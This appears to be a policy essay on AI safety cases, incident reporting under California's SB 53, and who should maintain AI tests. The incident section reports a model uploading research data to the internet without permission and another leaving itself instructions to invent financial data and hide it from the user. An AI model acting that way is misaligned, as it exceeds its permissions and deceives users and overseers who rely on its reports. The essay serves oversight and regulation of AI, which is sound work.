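The worst known failure of a safety case involved a British military aircraft, the Nimrod. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed its safety case not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people working on it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe, and gathered support for that conclusion.

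Engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for AI could have the same problem. They work at a centre for safe AI at the University of York and draw on safety engineering, in which a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Most proposals for AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a model, and the developer in effect argues that the model is safe because nobody could make it misbehave. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the tests are only one step in the argument.

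They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. If the evidence is that testers failed to produce such an attack, for example, someone still has to explain why a better-equipped attacker would also fail.

The comparison with engines is limited because aerospace engineers know which design decisions make an engine safer, while AI developers often have to train a model to find out how it behaves. Training records can show that a developer didn't reward cheating, but not that the model never learned to cheat. Evidence from development should therefore supplement pre-release tests, and for now the argument that a model is safe will have to rely more on those tests than it would for an engine.

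Feakins and colleagues discuss a more basic objection from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An employee whose job is to argue that a model is safe has a reason to look for reassuring facts, as the Nimrod's contractors did. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a checklist as a partial remedy. Developers use it to check whether they have looked for evidence against their claim and for other interpretations of the evidence in its favour, and whether somebody on the team is assigned to constantly challenge the argument. A colleague may still hesitate to challenge a launch that the chief executive wants. A regulator that can reject the case and pays its own experts to attack it would be a more dependable critic.

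### Incident reports and investigations

A safety case that sounded convincing before release may turn out to be wrong, so the law also has to ensure that problems are reported to someone who can act on them. OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour on 16 September 2026 and promised to publish such reports more systematically. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes one model that uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer, and another that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Under OpenAI's policy, an incident can qualify for disclosure even if it caused no harm.

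California's legal definition is much narrower. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the incidents that developers must report to the state under SB 53. They include unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's safety controls. The invented financial data would probably not count, because the model was deceiving a user. Even the Hugging Face attack does not clearly qualify. Nobody was hurt, so the duty to report it might depend on whether the agents' behaviour counted as deceiving OpenAI.

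The narrow definition keeps the state from receiving too many trivial reports, but it excludes most near misses, which are how investigators learn about a danger before it kills anyone. A law could require reports of serious incidents within days and a summary of lesser ones every few months.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI said that its six cases don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs. If two companies each report six incidents, but one monitored 100 million agent sessions and the other monitored one million, their rates differ by a factor of 100. A company that monitored nothing would report no incidents. Developers should therefore have to report how much they monitored, and regulators shouldn't punish a company merely for finding more problems than its rivals.

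Reports are most useful when testers use them to change the tests. After a model uploads a file without permission, testers can add that situation to their benchmark, much as the airbag deaths led to tests with smaller dummies. They can do this only if the report has enough detail to reproduce the situation, so the authorities may need a confidential version as well as the public one.

Someone also has to check that the reports are complete. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, California may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. A penalty of up to $1 million for a false statement won't deter a company that expects nobody to find out. The other duties become credible when a regulator can demand documents, question staff and test a model directly.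 The European Commission has these powers, but California's law mostly doesn't provide them.

### The Carnegie report on California

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, advises on how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes an evidence dilemma in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and government bodies check their claims.

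This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows which tests work. But SB 53 develops the trust more than the verification, since it doesn't require any outside evaluation. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its evaluators and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also raise the question of how much detail a company's safety framework must contain. This matters because a company that writes a vague framework will find it easier to comply.

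Eight days after the report came out, experts advising California's governor proposed a more direct solution. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they recommended that the state set baseline standards for every company and require independent testing during training and both before and after release. Under their proposal, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. A common baseline would solve the problem of vague frameworks, but the state would have to decide which tests to use and what counts as passing. The legislature may reject or weaken these recommendations.

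Such a system will be hard to staff, because a state that wants to check the companies' claims has to compete with those companies for people who know how. Since finishing their work on the Carnegie report, for example, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Another writer has moved to the California office that receives incident reports.

### Who should maintain the tests and revise the thresholds?

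SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to report every year from 2027 on whether the state should update the law's definitions of covered models and developers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on such updates. An annual report is slow for a field in which a model can fall behind in a few months, and it changes nothing until legislators act on it. It would be faster to let an agency change the threshold directly, as the EU lets the Commission do, with a right of appeal. The agency should also have to review the threshold when a test saturates or a serious incident involves a model below it.

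Maintaining the tests is a separate job, which Jake Taylor proposes giving to CAISI. Taylor helped to set up the US government's AI testing at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (August 2026), he asks the agency to create a public tier of tests alongside the government's classified ones, beginning with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of AI-generated material. CAISI's engineers would work inside AI companies. Taylor compares this to chip factories, which measure a wafer after every step because a test at the end shows only that the wafer has failed. He admits that the original federal programme lacked the money and access to work this way.

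He objects to a rival plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, under which the leading developers would fund a standards body and voluntarily submit their models to it. Taylor thinks this places the measurement inside the institutions being measured. A public agency has a better claim to independence, as long as Congress pays for it and it can require developers to give it access. CAISI currently tests models by agreement with their developers, so embedding its engineers would be enough only if the companies also had to admit them.

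Taylor would use government purchasing to give the tests practical force. Federal agencies could require any AI system they buy to come with evidence of which limits were checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. NIST has run a similar scheme for encryption products since 1995, and Taylor credits it with creating a market for trustworthy ones. Purchasing rules are quicker to introduce than a new statute, and they would also help ordinary customers who buy the same product. However, they wouldn't cover a model that a company keeps for itself, and a developer could avoid the tests by giving up its government sales.

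Taylor also points to encryption in answer to the worry that publishing a test teaches people how to evade it. The algorithms that protect federal computers are public, and people trust them partly because outsiders have tried to break them. This is a good argument for publishing test methods but not current test questions, which are more like an encryption system's secret key. In biodefence, some questions might themselves help somebody build a weapon.

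CAISI should probably not also set the legal thresholds. An agency that wrote the test, chose the pass mark and judged the results would have little reason to admit that its test had stopped working. A separate regulator that set the pass mark could ask CAISI for the test's detection rate and when it was last revised, and refuse to rely on the test if CAISI couldn't provide them.
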